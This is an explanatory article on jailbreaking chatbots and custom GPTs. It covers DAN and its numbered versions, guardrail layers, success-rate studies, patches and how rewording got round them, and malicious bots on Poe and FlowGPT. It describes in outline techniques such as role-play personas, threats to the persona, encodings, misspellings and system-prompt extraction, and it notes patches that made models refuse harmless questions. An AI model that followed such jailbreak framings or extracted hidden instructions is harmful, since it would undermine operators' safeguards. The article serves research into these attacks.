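# Custom-GPT jailbreaks and the contest over chatbot guardrails

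## How chatbots are guarded and what a custom GPT is

A jailbreak prompt is text meant to make a chatbot answer requests its operator has forbidden. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Without further measures, such a model will help with most things it has learned about, including harmful ones. Operators therefore add guardrails, which are any measures, trained into the model or placed around it, that keep a chatbot from giving forbidden answers. Users were already trading jailbreak prompts before the end of 2022.

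In 2023, jailbreak prompts began to appear inside ready-made chatbots. Several sites let anyone set up a chatbot and share it, and in November of that year OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user (the "builder") configures and can share with others. Someone who opened a bot containing a jailbreak could use it without seeing the prompt. Operators responded with patches, such as removing a bot, adding a filter rule or retraining a model, and users altered their prompts to get around them, which is called re-circumvention. This exchange has continued for as long as custom GPTs have existed. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs from December 2026.

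### The path of one message

A forbidden question sent to a large commercial chatbot typically goes through an account check, a filter, a set of instructions, the model, a second filter and, later, a review. Operators arrange these layers differently, and some skip one or two. The times given here for patching each layer are rough estimates based on the kind of work involved.

The first safeguard is the user's account. Anyone can view a custom GPT's public page, but they have to sign in to chat with it, according to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Signing in ties the messages to an account that the operator can restrict or close. Closing an account takes minutes once somebody has decided to do it, but a jailbreak prompt used there will work just as well from another account.

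An input classifier then scores the message. This is a separate model, usually a much smaller one, that can block a request before the main model responds. Operators can add a rule against a known phrase the same day, but it fails as soon as someone rewords the phrase. Retraining the classifier on many variants of a jailbreak should catch rewordings too, but this probably takes days or weeks because the operator has to collect the variants and check that harmless messages still get through.

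If the message passes, the service puts instructions in front of it that tell the model how to behave. The user normally doesn't see them. The operator writes some of these instructions and, in a custom GPT, the builder writes others. Rewriting a paragraph of them is about the easiest fix available, and the change can apply from the next conversation. But the instructions are a weak defence because they work only if the model gives the operator's text priority over the user's, and many jailbreak prompts are designed to overturn that priority.

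The next guardrail is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline forbidden requests. The model holds no list of banned topics that an engineer could edit, so its developer has to train it further, test it for side effects and release it again, which probably takes weeks or months. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an indirect hint of the lag. It says that the Model Spec, a public document describing how OpenAI's models should behave, is meant to be zero to three months ahead of what the models currently do. Even then, according to the same essay, training falls short because no training process can cover every situation and because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. The second reason seems more important for jailbreaks, since a model that has learned to refuse a request in its usual wording may have learned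 mostly about the wording.

An output classifier scores the answer as it is generated and can cut it off. It has an advantage over the input classifier because a useful forbidden answer has to contain the forbidden material, however strange the question was. The exception is an answer that disguises the material, such as by writing it backwards, in cipher or in another language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model to treat such text as the same material, but a classifier has to learn the equivalence separately. Patching the output classifier takes about as long as patching the input classifier.

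Finally, the operator can review its logs. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for violations of its usage policies, and after human review it may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. Reviewing logs happens too late to stop the first answer, but it gives the operator the text of the jailbreak and the examples needed to retrain a classifier.

OpenAI calls this stacking "defense in depth". If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. For example, if the input classifier misses 10% of forbidden requests, the model answers 20% of those, and the output classifier misses 10% of the answers, one forbidden request in 500 gets through (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002). But the layers often don't fail independently. A request in cipher, with an answer in cipher, may get past both classifiers for the same reason.

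### What a builder sets, and what others can see

OpenAI promised in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPTs*, that anyone could make a custom GPT without writing code. Users made over three million within two months, according to *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues' measurement study of the bots in OpenAI's public directory, the GPT Store. The store opened in January 2024.

To build a custom GPT, a person fills in a form, which OpenAI's help page *Creating and editing GPTs* explains field by field. The public sees the name, the description and a few "conversation starters" (sample prompts a visitor can click). The instructions set the bot's behaviour and apply to every conversation. Under "knowledge", the builder can upload up to 20 files of up to 512 megabytes each for the bot to draw on. The builder can also switch on built-in tools: web search, image generation, a workspace for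 longer drafts, and a code interpreter that runs calculations. A bot can use outside services through either "apps" or "actions", but not both. Apps are services that the user has connected to ChatGPT. Actions call an external API (an interface through which one program requests data or work from another) chosen by the builder.

Builders can recommend a model for their custom GPT, but users may switch to any other they have access to, and when OpenAI retires a model it moves the bots to a similar current one. Instructions that got around one model's refusal training may therefore stop working later, even if nobody has changed the bot.

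Shen and colleagues sent each bot with a forbidden purpose its own conversation starters, recorded the traffic behind the replies, and found that 79.91% of the bots used no tools. Bots that called an external API were more likely to answer inappropriate queries. In the illegal-activity category, their answer rate was on average 22.81% higher than that of bots without tools. One explanation is that an API brings in server material that OpenAI's refusal training didn't cover. But builders who connect a server may also be more determined than the rest, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

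The bot's page shows visitors the public fields, the builder's profile, ratings, a rough count of conversations and which kinds of tool are on, but not the instructions. When Shen and colleagues collected the data behind these pages, the field for instructions was empty for every account except the builder's own, although the data did include the full configuration of external APIs and the types of the knowledge files. The empty field gives the instructions little protection, since the model receives them as input and users can sometimes get it to repeat them. Builders cannot read other people's conversations with their bots.

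For company accounts, OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists three levels of sharing, which let a colleague chat with a bot, view its settings or edit it. The organisation can also retrieve the conversations through a compliance system.

All this makes jailbroken bots hard to count from outside. Shen and colleagues identified "misused GPTs", bots whose purpose breaks OpenAI's policies, from their names, descriptions and conversation starters. This method includes a bot that advertises tax evasion even if its instructions contain no jailbreak, but misses a jailbroken bot with a bland name.

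### Whose instructions count

A custom GPT mixes text from OpenAI, from a builder and from a user, and the three can conflict. OpenAI's answer is a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec the levels run as follows:

1. Root: rules in the Spec itself, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules from OpenAI that can vary, for example with the product or the user's age.
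3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person chatting.
5. Guideline: defaults, such as those on tone, that context alone can override.

Quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs rank below all of these and have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

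"Developer" mostly means a customer who builds software on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI also lists custom GPTs as a case where outsiders act as developers. So a builder's instructions rank above the user's and below OpenAI's. Researchers, including Shen and colleagues, often call these instructions the "system prompt". They belong to the third level, although that name suggests the second.

Two of OpenAI's worked examples illustrate this position. In the first, a developer has set up a maths tutor that gives hints but never the full solution, and a pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. In the second, a developer has told a library assistant to output any book in full. Asked for a book's full text, the model should decline and offer a summary, because respect for creators' rights is a root rule. A builder can narrow what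 a bot does and change many of its defaults, but cannot lift OpenAI's prohibitions. On paper, instructions declaring that the model has no rules have no effect. The root rules should stay in force even if a system message announces a "safety testing mode" without safety policies, or if someone tries moral pleas, clever readings of the Spec or talking the model into a different persona.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises it. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged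 the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root rules. The rule about controlling side effects dropped from root to user level, and manipulation by third parties is now listed as a separate risk. Neither change appears to affect where a builder's instructions rank.

The chain of command describes how a model should behave, but only training enforces it. The application sets the label on each message, so a user can't gain OpenAI's authority by typing the word "system". But the model processes the labels and messages as one long text, and it has to have learned how much each label counts. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and jailbreaks exploit those failures.

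### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and jailbroken bots

People use "jailbreak" loosely, and it helps to ask who wrote the offending text and who wants it to work.

In an ordinary jailbreak, the person who wants the forbidden answer also supplies the prompt, which has user-level authority. Copies of the prompt may be posted on many forums, so the operator can't withdraw it and has to change a classifier or the model instead.

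In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the chatbot will process. The person chatting is usually the victim. OpenAI's example is a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary, without noticing that the last line is an instruction for the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary, point out the odd line and send nothing. An injection doesn't have to ask for forbidden content, so a filter for dangerous topics may not flag "forward this email". The harm depends on what tools the chatbot has.

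The builder of a jailbroken bot puts the jailbreak into its instructions, so visitors can type their questions plainly, whether or not they know the jailbreak is there. The jailbreak then ranks as developer text, above the visitor's messages, and an input classifier that scores only those messages will never process it. Unlike with a pasted prompt, the operator can remove the bot. Everyone who relied on it then loses access at once, though the builder still has the text.

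The categories can overlap. A custom GPT with an action receives text from an outside server. If that text contains instructions, the result is a prompt injection inside the bot, whether the builder planned it or someone broke into the server.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests in a test that the chatbot answers when the jailbreak is used. If a tester uses the jailbreak to ask 100 forbidden questions and the chatbot answers 45, the rate is 45%. The rate depends at least as much on the test as on the jailbreak.

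The same jailbreak, used on the same chatbot, can have very different success rates depending on the mix of questions. In an example with invented numbers, a jailbreak gets answers to 80% of mild questions, such as requests for insults, and to 10% of severe ones, such as requests for help with weapons. A test with 50 of each gives 40 + 5 = 45 answers, the 45% above. With 90 mild questions and 10 severe ones, the result is 72 + 1, or 73%. With 10 mild and 90 severe, it is 8 + 9, or 17%. The chatbot might also have answered some of the mild questions without a jailbreak. If it would have answered 40% of the 90 mild questions anyway, then 36 of the 73 successes were not due to the jailbreak, which is why a careful test also asks the questions without it.

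Testers also have to decide what counts as an answer. A crude judge looks for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success. If an expert reads the 45 replies from the even mix and finds that 15 give only generalities and 12 are wrong, 18 remain, and the success rate falls from 45% to 18%. Automated judges are especially misleading when real successes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge wrongly passes 3% of the other 990, it will report about 40 successes, four times the real number.

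The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. A jailbreak that works one time in ten on a given question will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a paper that counts the best of ten will report a far higher figure than one that counts single attempts. Pooling different prompts has a similar effect. Ten prompts that each work on a different tenth of the questions have a combined success rate of 100%, but none of them is a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden requests in a domain.

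A low rate can mislead too, because a chatbot that refuses everything scores zero. To interpret the figure, readers also need the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the guardrails block.

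## Copied jailbreak prompts and the first patches, 2022 to 2023

By the end of ChatGPT's release day, 30 November 2022, users had found several ways round its refusals, which the blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected. Some people asked for forbidden material as fiction, a poem or lines for an actor, and others told the model that it had entered a special mode without rules. The post argues that the safeguards are futile in principle, because someone will find a prompt that brings out any capability a model has, however much its maker adjusts the answers. By 4 December, *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) was treating attempts to coax criminal ideas out of ChatGPT as a game.

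The first patches seem to have come in the same week. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a post of 5 December, tried the known methods on one question, how to hotwire a car, which ChatGPT refused to answer when asked plainly. A short request to switch modes had worked the day before. Now ChatGPT replied that it had no other mode, but a longer version of the same request still worked. Another known method, a bare order to ignore the content filter, did not work. A single failure is weak evidence of a patch, because the model picks its words partly at random and the same prompt can work on one try and fail on the next. But a short prompt failing while a longer variant works is the usual pattern when users get around a patch, and this post is a very early record of it.

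### DAN and its numbered versions

The best-known jailbreak of the period was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A DAN prompt asks ChatGPT to answer as a character called DAN, an AI without rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits the prompt to Walker, a 22-year-old student who posted it on Reddit in December 2022. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different Reddit user with the first instructions, dated 15 December. According to Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023), Walker spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt and meant the character to be neutral rather than evil.

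Within days, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even in character. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions with new numbers. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December 2022 and DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023. Someone also noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", could make ChatGPT drop the role.

DAN 5.0 followed on 4 February. Its author, u/SessionGloomy, added a game in which the character lost points for every refusal and would cease to exist at zero. The threat worked even though no user could carry it out. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model only predicts which words are likely to come next. Frightened compliance is a likely continuation after a threat.

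Three days later Reddit had both a DAN 6.0 and a shorter "Simple DAN", and OpenAI appeared to have added filters, Vice reported. Its reporter could still get ChatGPT to play DAN, but the character declined to use slurs or reveal secrets. Reddit users were wondering whether the name itself had become a trigger and whether to choose another.

OpenAI may not have blocked each version of DAN on purpose, although the numbering implies that it did. Users inferred the patches from prompts that stopped working, and the company declined to comment on DAN to either newsroom. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had said in December that OpenAI was updating the model every week, so a prompt could also have stopped working as a side effect of another change.

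In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested four DAN versions on the same 40 questions, asking each question five times. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. Ten of the questions concerned political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered every time, adding 50 successes to each version's total. Excluding those questions widens the gap between DAN 5.0 and the later versions, as DAN 5.0 succeeded in only 43 of the other 150 attempts, or 29%.

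Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's blocking of older versions. That is plausible, but they tested all four versions in the same period, and later authors may have written better prompts. Their creation dates are also doubtful. They date DAN 5.0 to 25 February, three weeks after it was posted on Reddit. That date may be when somebody copied it to the website where they found it.

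People wrote these prompts for various reasons. u/SessionGloomy told Getahun that it was fun and a chance to outdo the other DAN authors, but described it to Pero, in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, as a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship". David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, wanted some filters but thought OpenAI's had become too restrictive. DAN 6.0's creator objected to what he saw as political bias. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed with them. In an interview that Pero quotes, he said that people jailbroke ChatGPT because the company hadn't worked out how to give users enough control, and that the need for jailbreaks would shrink as it worked this out.

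### How the prompts spread

Most people who used jailbreak prompts did not need to write their own. In early 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could copy prompts, add their own and vote on how well they worked. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that Albert was gathering material from Reddit and other forums and sending a newsletter to several thousand readers.

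Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, made the largest study of this traffic. (Some of the same researchers later wrote *GPTRACKER*, the study of the GPT Store.) They searched 14 sources from December 2022 to December 2023 and extracted 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405, or 9.3%, were jailbreaks:

| Where | Sources searched | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 425 |
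| Discord, a chat platform with invitation-only groups | 6 groups | 469 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 sites | 509 |
| Public datasets | 2 datasets | 2 |

The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag or a post in a forum devoted to the subject. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (1 is perfect agreement). FlowGPT, a site where users share prompts, supplied 405 of the jailbreaks, more than any other source.

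Sharing jailbreak prompts was mostly the work of amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. Only 28 accounts shared prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each, and the most active posted 36 in three Discord groups over 250 days.

The team also grouped prompts by how much text they shared. This produced 131 clusters of similar prompts, which the study calls "communities". About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. Two accounts typically shared one of these small clusters across two sources over 42 days, and then it disappeared. The 11 largest clusters lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts and seven sources. The cluster containing the original DAN and its close variants ran from 8 January to 11 October 2023.

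These figures record how long people kept posting a prompt, not how long it worked. The study also found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the models behind ChatGPT in 2023), and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. But Shen and colleagues tested them on versions of the two models that OpenAI had frozen in March 2023, so the result doesn't show that the oldest prompt still worked after eight months of patches.

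Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. That lag is probably an underestimate for DAN, because the study's material from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum starts only in February 2023, and the earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from weeks after Walker's. The lag also varied a lot. One family, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection.

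From September 2023, more than three quarters of new jailbreak prompts each month came from the websites, as users began to combine prompts and models into ready-made bots.

Counting posts doesn't tell us how many people used the prompts in them. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. Many of the jailbreak prompts in them were exact copies of text circulating online. DAN had the most users, 531, and occurred 2,337 times. A prompt called Narotica occurred more often, 3,903 times, but had only 211 users. The seven most prominent prompts occurred 9,845 times in total. That is small compared with a million conversations, but it leaves out less common prompts, and people may have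 held back because they knew that researchers would read their chats.

### What the success rates measured

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all replaced the commercial models in these tests with newer ones, so the rates are not a reliable guide to chatbots in 2026.

Shen and colleagues took five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined each prompt with 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's policy forbade. They asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 test items (55 × 30 × 13 × 5). A response counted as a success only if it answered the question rather than just describing the topic. They ran the test on six models and also asked the questions without any jailbreak.

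| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

GPT-3.5 answered two in five forbidden questions without a jailbreak, mostly because OpenAI's written policy covered topics that the model had barely been trained to refuse. Political lobbying had the highest jailbreak success rate across the six models, 85.5%, and the researchers call it the most vulnerable area. But GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions when asked plainly and only 89.6% with a jailbreak, because some of the prompts made it less likely to answer. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer for illegal activity, where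 GPT-3.5's answer rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7% with an average prompt and to 100% with the best. For fraud, an average prompt raised the rate from 0.7% to 63.2%.

A jailbreak prompt's popularity did not reliably predict how well it worked. In a sample of 129 prompts from outside the large families, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time. Jailbreak prompts were about 50% longer than ordinary ones, but longer jailbreaks did not work significantly better than shorter ones.

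Separate filters helped little on average. OpenAI's moderation classifier lowered the success rate on GPT-3.5 by 9.1 percentage points, and two rival tools lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. But OpenAI's classifier lowered the success rate of the single most effective prompt by 43.1 points.

Liu and colleagues focused more on how the prompts were built, sorting 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat into ten patterns under three headings. "Pretending" prompts, which wrap the question in a role or scene, made up 97% of the collection. "Privilege escalation" prompts, which claim a higher level of access, made up 18%. "Attention shifting" prompts, which turn the question into a different kind of task such as translation, made up 6%. The shares total more than 100% because many prompts mixed types.

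By the study's counts, the prompts succeeded in 87.2% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. Its text gives 87.2% for GPT-4, which doesn't match the counts. Excluding the two unrestricted topics, the rates fall to 82.9% and 66.1%. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered in none of 25 attempts on fraud and none of 25 on illegal activity, so nearly all the successes on those topics were due to the jailbreaks. The comparison between patterns is much less reliable because the rates for the best pattern (93.5%) and the worst (69.0%) are each based on two prompts at most. Each pattern had 400 attempts, and each prompt was tried 200 times on each model.

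Later in 2023, an overlapping team reported far lower success rates in *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The team tried 85 prompts on four chatbots, replacing any mention of ChatGPT with the name of the chatbot being tested. The success rates were 21.12% for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, 7.13% with GPT-4, 0.63% for Microsoft's Bing Chat and 0.40% for Google's Bard. These percentages assume 1,700 attempts per chatbot and topic, but the described design implies 4,250, so the true rates may be lower still, though the ranking would be the same.

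GPT-3.5 may have dropped from 83% to 21% because OpenAI patched it between the two studies. But the later study tested the finished chatbots, while the earlier one appears to have queried the models through OpenAI's interface for programmers, so ChatGPT may have had protection that the bare models lacked. The two studies also used different questions. Neither study contains evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

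Deng and colleagues used response times to infer when Bing Chat and Bard filtered content. A chatbot that writes word by word takes longer to produce a longer answer, so the delay before a refusal shows roughly when a filter was triggered. When a forbidden question followed a harmless one, both services took about as long as they did for two harmless questions, which suggests that neither screened incoming messages. When the forbidden question came first, Bard stopped after little more than a second, compared with three to ten seconds for two harmless questions. The researchers concluded that both companies checked answers while the model was still writing them.

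That extra layer did offer protection, but part of the gap arose because people had written the prompts for ChatGPT. When the team trained a model to write new prompts, 14.51% of attempts succeeded on Bard and 13.63% on Bing Chat.

The rates differ again in Zhao and colleagues' logs of recorded conversations, where DAN succeeded 15.83% of the time and the other six prominent prompts between 38% and 71%. A reply counted as a success if an automatic classifier flagged it as toxic. This measure favours prompts for sexual content, and three of the four most used prompts advertise such content in their names. A calm, accurate explanation of how to commit fraud would probably have counted as a failure, so DAN may have worked more than 15.83% of the time.

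### The patch of November 2023

The clearest measurement of an early patch comes from three dated versions of GPT-3.5, which Shen and colleagues tested with the same prompts.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

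Between June and November, the average prompt became much less effective, and the success rates of 39 of the 55 fell below 10%. Yet the model was no more reluctant than before to answer forbidden questions asked directly. When the researchers attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as 1 + 1, the model refused those too. OpenAI had apparently taught it, or a filter in front of it, to recognise the prompts themselves, which caused some over-refusal. The company hadn't announced any such safeguard.

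Small changes in wording weakened the safeguard. Misspelling 1%, 5% or 10% of the words in the most effective prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7% respectively. Machine translation into Chinese and back raised the rate to 60.0%, and paraphrasing by a chatbot raised it to about 70%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewrites to produce a version that succeeded more often than the original.

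The patch still had some effect, as the average success rate after rewriting was between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, well below the 68.5% of March. Three prompts from the smaller families also got past it unaltered, with success rates above 80%, perhaps because OpenAI had never collected them.

The model may have improved earlier. Zhao and colleagues saw the share of toxic replies in their logs fall sharply after June 2023 and credit an OpenAI update of 27 June. But the March and June versions in the table differ by less than two points, so if that update made the model safer, it probably did so more for ordinary requests than for jailbreaks.

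### Two causes in the training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and most later work starts from them.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against one another. The conflict is visible in the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4's training built. In simplified form, the training maximises

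R − β·D + γ·L

where R is a score for answers that people prefer, including proper refusals, D is the distance between the new model and the original text-predicting one, L measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and β and γ are weights. Suppose a prompt gets the model to begin its answer with eager agreement. In ordinary text a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the D and L terms favour carrying on, even though R favours stopping. DAN exploits this conflict with a dense set of instructions about the character and a fixed label with which each answer must begin.

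Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety evaluations. GPT-4 answered seven (22%) when the prompt dictated an agreeable opening and two (6%) when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. That difference is only five requests, and a second comparison is more convincing. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when the prompt forbade the usual phrases of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. On Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, dictating the opening had no effect, but banning refusal phrases worked on 16% of the requests.

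The second cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns to read and write from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples, so it has abilities that refusal training didn't cover, such as reading unusual encodings. When the question and answer were both in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 answered only 3% because it couldn't make sense of the encoded text, so the method became effective when OpenAI built a more capable model. Wei and colleagues argue from this that larger models and more data won't fix the problem by themselves, and that a filter has to be about as capable as the model it protects.

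The strongest prompts exploited both causes. One combination of simple methods worked on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3, and it did about as well on 317 new requests.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play prompt failed on it, including a popular one from Jailbreak Chat that worked for 75% of the requests on GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless question framed the same way, much as GPT-3.5 later did with 1 + 1. Other kinds of prompt still worked, and at least one of the tested methods succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

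All this evidence is indirect. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data or inner workings, and their controls show that the wording matters but not which part of the training is responsible. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood and treated the two causes as a leading hypothesis to refine. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that the second cause is supported by attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. The November patch also fits the second cause, because it weakened when someone misspelled one word in twenty, which suggests that it had learned the examples better than the rule.

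Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 a role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat as an ordinary user message, and the prompt failed on all 32 requests. When they put it in the system prompt instead, it worked on 53% of the requests with GPT-4 and 88% with GPT-3.5. This result bears directly on custom GPTs because a person who set up a bot for others could put text in the system prompt, which an ordinary ChatGPT user could not do.

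## Jailbroken bots on Poe, FlowGPT and the GPT Store, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, the websites Poe (run by the question-and-answer company Quora) and FlowGPT gave people who couldn't program an easy way to publish their own bots. Users chose a model and wrote a system prompt, text that came before every conversation. Some put a jailbreak in the prompt.

Anyone who relies on a pasted jailbreak has to know that such prompts exist, find one that still works, copy it into each new conversation and look for a replacement after the next patch. With a bot, the builder does this work for every user, and visitors open a link and type a question. If a patch breaks the jailbreak, the builder can rewrite the instructions, and everyone who uses the bot gets the new version automatically.

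The jailbreak also goes in the place meant for trusted instructions. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, describe a custom GPT's instructions as "authoritative policy" for the model. The system-prompt experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that a jailbreak can be much stronger there, though it tested a single prompt on models from early 2023. Wu and colleagues point out that text in the conversation can override the effect of the instructions, so putting a jailbreak in them doesn't guarantee control of the model.

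### Malicious bots on Poe and FlowGPT

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) provide the fullest evidence on these early bots in *Malla*, their abbreviation for a malicious application built on a language model. They looked for the ability to create malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and phishing web pages. They found 198 public bots on Poe and FlowGPT, and 14 paid services advertised on underground markets.

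The team looked for public bots by searching both sites for 73 keywords taken from the underground advertisements, then used a classifier for sexual and offensive text to pick out suspicious ones. They asked each of these bots for malicious material, making every request three times, and kept the bot if at least one of the three answers was usable. To count as usable, code had to compile, an email had to be readable, and a web page had to run in a browser.

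| | Poe | FlowGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bots found by keyword | 575 | 174 |
| Flagged as suspicious | 417 | 154 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 125 | 73 |
| Malicious bots with visible instructions | 91 | 52 |
| Builders of the malicious bots | 109 | 54 |
| Malicious bots still available in March 2024 | 87 | 63 |

Malicious bots made up 22% of the search results on Poe and 42% on FlowGPT, but their share of all bots on the two sites was presumably much smaller, because the search keywords came from criminal advertisements. Of the 198 malicious bots, 184 could write malicious code, 80 could write phishing emails and 31 could make phishing pages. Most builders had made only one of these bots.

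For 143 of the bots, anyone could read the instructions on the bot's page. The builders of the other 55 had hidden them, so the researchers used a known type of prompt that gets a model to repeat the text it received before the conversation, and recovered instructions for 54 of the 55. To check the method, they tried it on the 143 bots with public instructions. It succeeded 93% of the time, and the recovered text scored 0.88 for similarity of wording and 0.83 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The recovered instructions are therefore good approximations, but probably not exact copies.

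Lin and colleagues count 197 of the 198 bots as having jailbreak prompts. This is somewhat generous, because they treat any instructions a malicious bot had as its jailbreak. Two of the bots ran on Pygmalion-13B, an openly available model adapted by its makers for uninhibited role play, and a bot on such a model hardly needs a jailbreak. Another 174 ran on GPT-3.5, which at the time answered many forbidden questions when asked plainly. But the vocabulary of the instructions suggests that most of them were jailbreaks. Typical words in the visible instructions include "unethical", "restriction" and "evil", and "dan" is among the top ten terms in the hidden ones. Builders seem to have given their bots the kind of prompt already circulating on Reddit and Discord.

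Of the remaining bots, 16 ran on Anthropic's Claude models and six on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 may have been the favourite because it had no message limit and more jailbreak prompts existed for it.

Bots with built-in jailbreaks were still unreliable. When the researchers asked for phishing pages, bots on Poe refused on ethical grounds 55% of the time and those on FlowGPT 48% of the time. Requests for malicious code produced code that compiled 26% of the time on Poe and 30% on FlowGPT. These averages may make the bots look more reliable than they were, because the sample excluded any bot that never gave a usable answer.

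FlowGPT also published how often people used each bot. The malicious ones averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary bots from the site's main page. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of how widespread criminal misuse had become, but a few heavily used bots could have raised the average for the 73 malicious ones. A bot also counted as malicious if it could write malicious code, whatever people used it for. Many visitors may have wanted sexual role play or just a chatbot that refused less, as the most used jailbreaks in Zhao and colleagues' conversation logs suggest.

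The first malicious bot on FlowGPT dates from 27 February 2023, and the number of such bots grew fastest in April and September. Poe does not publish its bots' creation dates.

The researchers reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the names of the bots, and FlowGPT did not reply. By March 2024, 30% of the malicious bots had disappeared from Poe and 14% from FlowGPT, but there is no clear evidence that the reports were the reason. Most of the bots ran on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's November 2023 version of that model resisted most copied jailbreaks. If the two sites switched to that version, some of the bots still online may have stopped working.

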